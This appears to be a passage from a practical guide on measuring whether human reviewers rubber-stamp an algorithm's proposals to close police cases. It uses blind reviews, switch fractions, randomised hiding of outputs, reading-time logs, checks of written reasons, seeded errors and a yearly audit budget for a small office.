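Suppose an algorithm proposes to close 200 cases. Reviewers who see the proposal close 190 of them (95%), and reviewers who don't see it close 164 (82%). Ordinary differences of opinion would lower both figures about equally, so the gap of 13 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the proposal swayed reviewers.

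The gap doesn't show which reviewer was right. Suppose the first reviewer closed 28 cases that the blind reviewer would have kept open. A third person, who knows neither decision, reads those 28 and would keep 14 open. Then at least 14 of the 190 approvals, about 7%, were mistakes. There may be more, because the third person never sees viable cases that both reviewers closed.

The blind reviewer must not be able to guess the algorithm's output. If the pile contains only proposed closures, reviewers will soon notice, so the office should mix in cases that the algorithm passed. The blind reviewer should also work under normal time pressure. Someone who has 20 minutes for a file that the first reviewer had to decide in three will find more, and the comparison will then mostly measure the effect of the extra time.

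### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

The same person can act as their own comparison by recording a decision before the software reveals the algorithm's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures from research of this kind. One is the switch fraction:

switch fraction = times the reviewer adopted the algorithm's answer ÷ times they initially disagreed with it

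The other, the weight of advice, applies when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (algorithm's answer − first answer)

If a sergeant puts the chance of solving a burglary at 30%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the sergeant has moved halfway toward the algorithm's estimate and so given its advice a weight of 0.5.

Neither measure shows whether reviewers switch in the right cases. Suppose two sergeants each disagree with the algorithm 100 times, and the algorithm is right in 60 of those cases. Both switch 55 times. One switches in 45 of the 60 cases where the algorithm is right and 10 of the 40 where it is wrong, and ends up with 25 errors. The other switches in 33 of the 60 and 22 of the 40, and ends up with 49 errors. To tell them apart, the office has to establish the right answer in at least a sample of the disagreements.

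The early decision is most useful if the reviewer reached it independently. Faas and colleagues, drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, distinguish arrangements in which the person and the system judge a case separately from those in which the system has already influenced how the person sees it. An office can slip from the first to the second without noticing. For example, in a queue sorted by score, a case's position hints at its score before the reviewer clicks to see it. The software should therefore lock the first decision, record its time, and hide anything that hints at the output until then.

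The measure would not work if reviewers made their first decisions carelessly. Decisions that take a few seconds and never vary are one sign of this. California's race-blind charging law produces a similar pair of decisions, so some prosecutors' offices already have software that could store both.

### Hiding the output at random

An office can also hide the algorithm's output in a random share of cases, as in the Dane County bail trial, and compare reviewers' decisions with and without it. A person still decides every case, so this design is easier to justify than planting errors in live cases.

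In a hypothetical test, reviewers decide 1,000 cases that the algorithm would close. They see its proposal in 500 of them and close 80%. In the other 500 they see no proposal and close 70%. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. A small office with only 100 cases in each group would have a margin of about 12 points, too wide to conclude anything from the same difference.

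Random assignment also makes it possible to compare errors when no one knows the outcome of closed cases, using the reasoning that Ben-Michael and colleagues applied to bail:

| | Proposal shown | Proposal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 |
| Kept open and solved | 30 | 35 |
| Kept open and not solved | 70 | 115 |
| Closed, so nobody knows | 400 | 350 |

Chance decided which cases went into which group, so both should have contained about the same number of solvable ones. Showing the proposal therefore lost about 5 solved cases and saved 45 fruitless investigations. A chief constable might accept that trade for shoplifting and refuse it for stalking. (A difference of 5 could easily be chance, so a real office would need more cases.)

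The comparison works only if the proposal affects the case through the reviewer alone. If detectives can also see the score, they may try harder on cases with favorable scores. If reviewers set aside cases that have no proposal, or ask a colleague for the score, the office should still count each case in its original group to keep the two groups comparable.

If there is no difference, reviewers may be ignoring the proposal, they may be using the same reasoning as the algorithm, or they may have learned from the other cases to predict its proposals.

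### Reading time and files opened

Case software can record when a reviewer opens a file, which documents they view and when they decide. The most useful figure from these logs is the share of decisions that were too quick:

share too quick = decisions made in less time than the file takes to read ÷ all decisions

A 1,200-word witness statement takes about five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who closes the case after 40 seconds has not read the full statement. Skimming can be legitimate, so an office should base its minimum review time on the parts of the file that the decision depends on. The EDPS notes that the time a reviewer needs varies with the task. Checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

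Logs are much better at proving that a review did not happen than that one did. *Looks Fine to Me* deals with this by separately measuring how careful people think they were, what they did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed the planted defect. A log captures only the second of these. A reviewer can open every document, leave the window up while away from the desk, and still approve closing a case that should have stayed open.

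Patterns in review time across many cases are harder to fake than the time for a single case. Careful readers generally take longer over longer files. If a reviewer's median is 50 seconds for two-page files and 55 seconds for twenty-page files, file length has almost no effect on how long they spend. Comparing the time spent on cases with seeded errors and on sound cases also helps, since a reviewer who notices a problem usually slows down.

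Setting a minimum reading time as a target would ruin the measure, because staff would simply wait until the time had passed. Targets that reward volume do more harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to demand repayments between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. If reading times fall just after a new target comes in, the target is probably a cause, and the office can ask whoever set it.

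### Written reasons

Offices that demand reasons can check whether they contain anything specific. An auditor removes names and dates, counts how many reasons are nearly identical, and then looks for facts:

share specific = reasons citing a correct fact from the file that the algorithm's output did not contain ÷ reasons checked

Suppose that in 140 of 200 approvals, the reviewer writes only "no viable lines of enquiry". In another 30, the reviewer mentions a fact that was absent from the algorithm's output, such as a neighbour who was away that night, and the auditor confirms 27 of these facts in the case file. The share of approvals with such a confirmed fact is 27 out of 200, or 13.5%.

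The other 140 reviewers' notes aren't necessarily evidence of bad work. Hundreds of bicycle thefts have no witness and no footage, and one sentence is enough for those. The stock phrase is stronger evidence of a poor review when the file contains a lead. The auditor should therefore compare the stock-phrase notes with the case files rather than just count them.

In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. This log leaves out approvals, so an auditor also needs the reasons for a random sample of them. Language models have made even good reasons easier to fake, since a reviewer can use one to write a specific, fluent justification for any decision. Comparing the reasons with access logs catches the clumsier fakes, such as a note about camera footage that the reviewer never opened.

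### Matching the measures to the arrangement

Each of the four arrangements hides different errors, so an office should start with the measure that reaches them:

| Arrangement | Start with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A sample of held-back cases | A sample of the reviewers' own rejections |
| Check on rejections | Seeded wrong closures | A sample of approved closures |
| Queue | A sample of unread cases, with waiting times at each rank | Random order for a small part of the list |
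| Attached recommendation | Seeded wrong recommendations | A judgement recorded first, or the output hidden at random |

When reviewers check rejections, the two measures can be checked against each other. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of seeded errors, the log shows 20 overrides, and a sample of 300 from 7,000 approved closures contains 6 viable cases. The sample suggests that about 140 wrong closures remain. If reviewers had caught half of all real errors, they would have overridden about 140 more. With only 20 overrides, they caught at most 20 of about 160 errors, or 12.5%. Even at the low end of the sampling range, with about 50 wrong closures remaining, they would have caught under 30%. The seeded errors must have been easier to catch than real ones, or the reviewers recognised them as tests.

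When cases wait in a queue, the office needs to decide when an unread case counts as lost. A harassment report that waits three weeks is in practice closed, whatever its official status. The office should sample from cases past that point and use waiting times to see how quickly cases reach it.

### A minimum set for a small office

A small office can't run all of this. One with four full-time reviewers could learn most of what it needs in a year from a screened-out sample, a set of seeded cases, a modest blind review and a monthly look at the logs. The times are assumptions:

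| Yearly task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of held-back or closed cases | 300 | 15 | 75 |
| Prepare seeded errors | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Prepare seeded cases with right outputs | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Reviewers' time on the seeded cases | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Blind second review | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Third reader for disputed cases | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Check logs and written reasons | 12 | 60 | 12 |
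| Write the plan and the annual report | | | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **207** |

If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, 207 hours is about 3% of the team's time and costs about £6,200 at £30 an hour. An office that can spare only 75 hours should spend them on the sample, because it measures what victims lose regardless of whether the algorithm or the reviewer is at fault.

The people who run the checks should not report to whoever chose the algorithm. Two neighbouring offices could audit each other, which would also make it harder for reviewers to learn to recognise a colleague's tests. Each office should set out in its plan beforehand how it will respond to each result. For example, it might lower the filter's threshold if the sample suggests that the filter loses more than 200 viable cases a year, or cut caseloads if the catch rate falls below 50%.

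Reviewers should hear the results so that they don't start to doubt that their work matters. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study came to doubt this, and the team used their feedback to update the AI assistant only once.

### What these measures miss

All these measures depend on a standard for what counts as viable, and none of them tests whether that standard is good. If a force has always regarded harassment between former partners as a private matter, its panel will find nothing wrong with a sample of closed harassment reports. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A panel from outside the force, perhaps including people who work with victims, would reduce this problem.

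The measures also do not cover what happens before or after the review. If a victim gives up halfway through an online form, there is no case to sample. A reviewer may rightly keep a case open, but an overloaded detective may close it the next morning. The office would then record a caught error, even though the victim would get the same letter as if the reviewer had closed the case.
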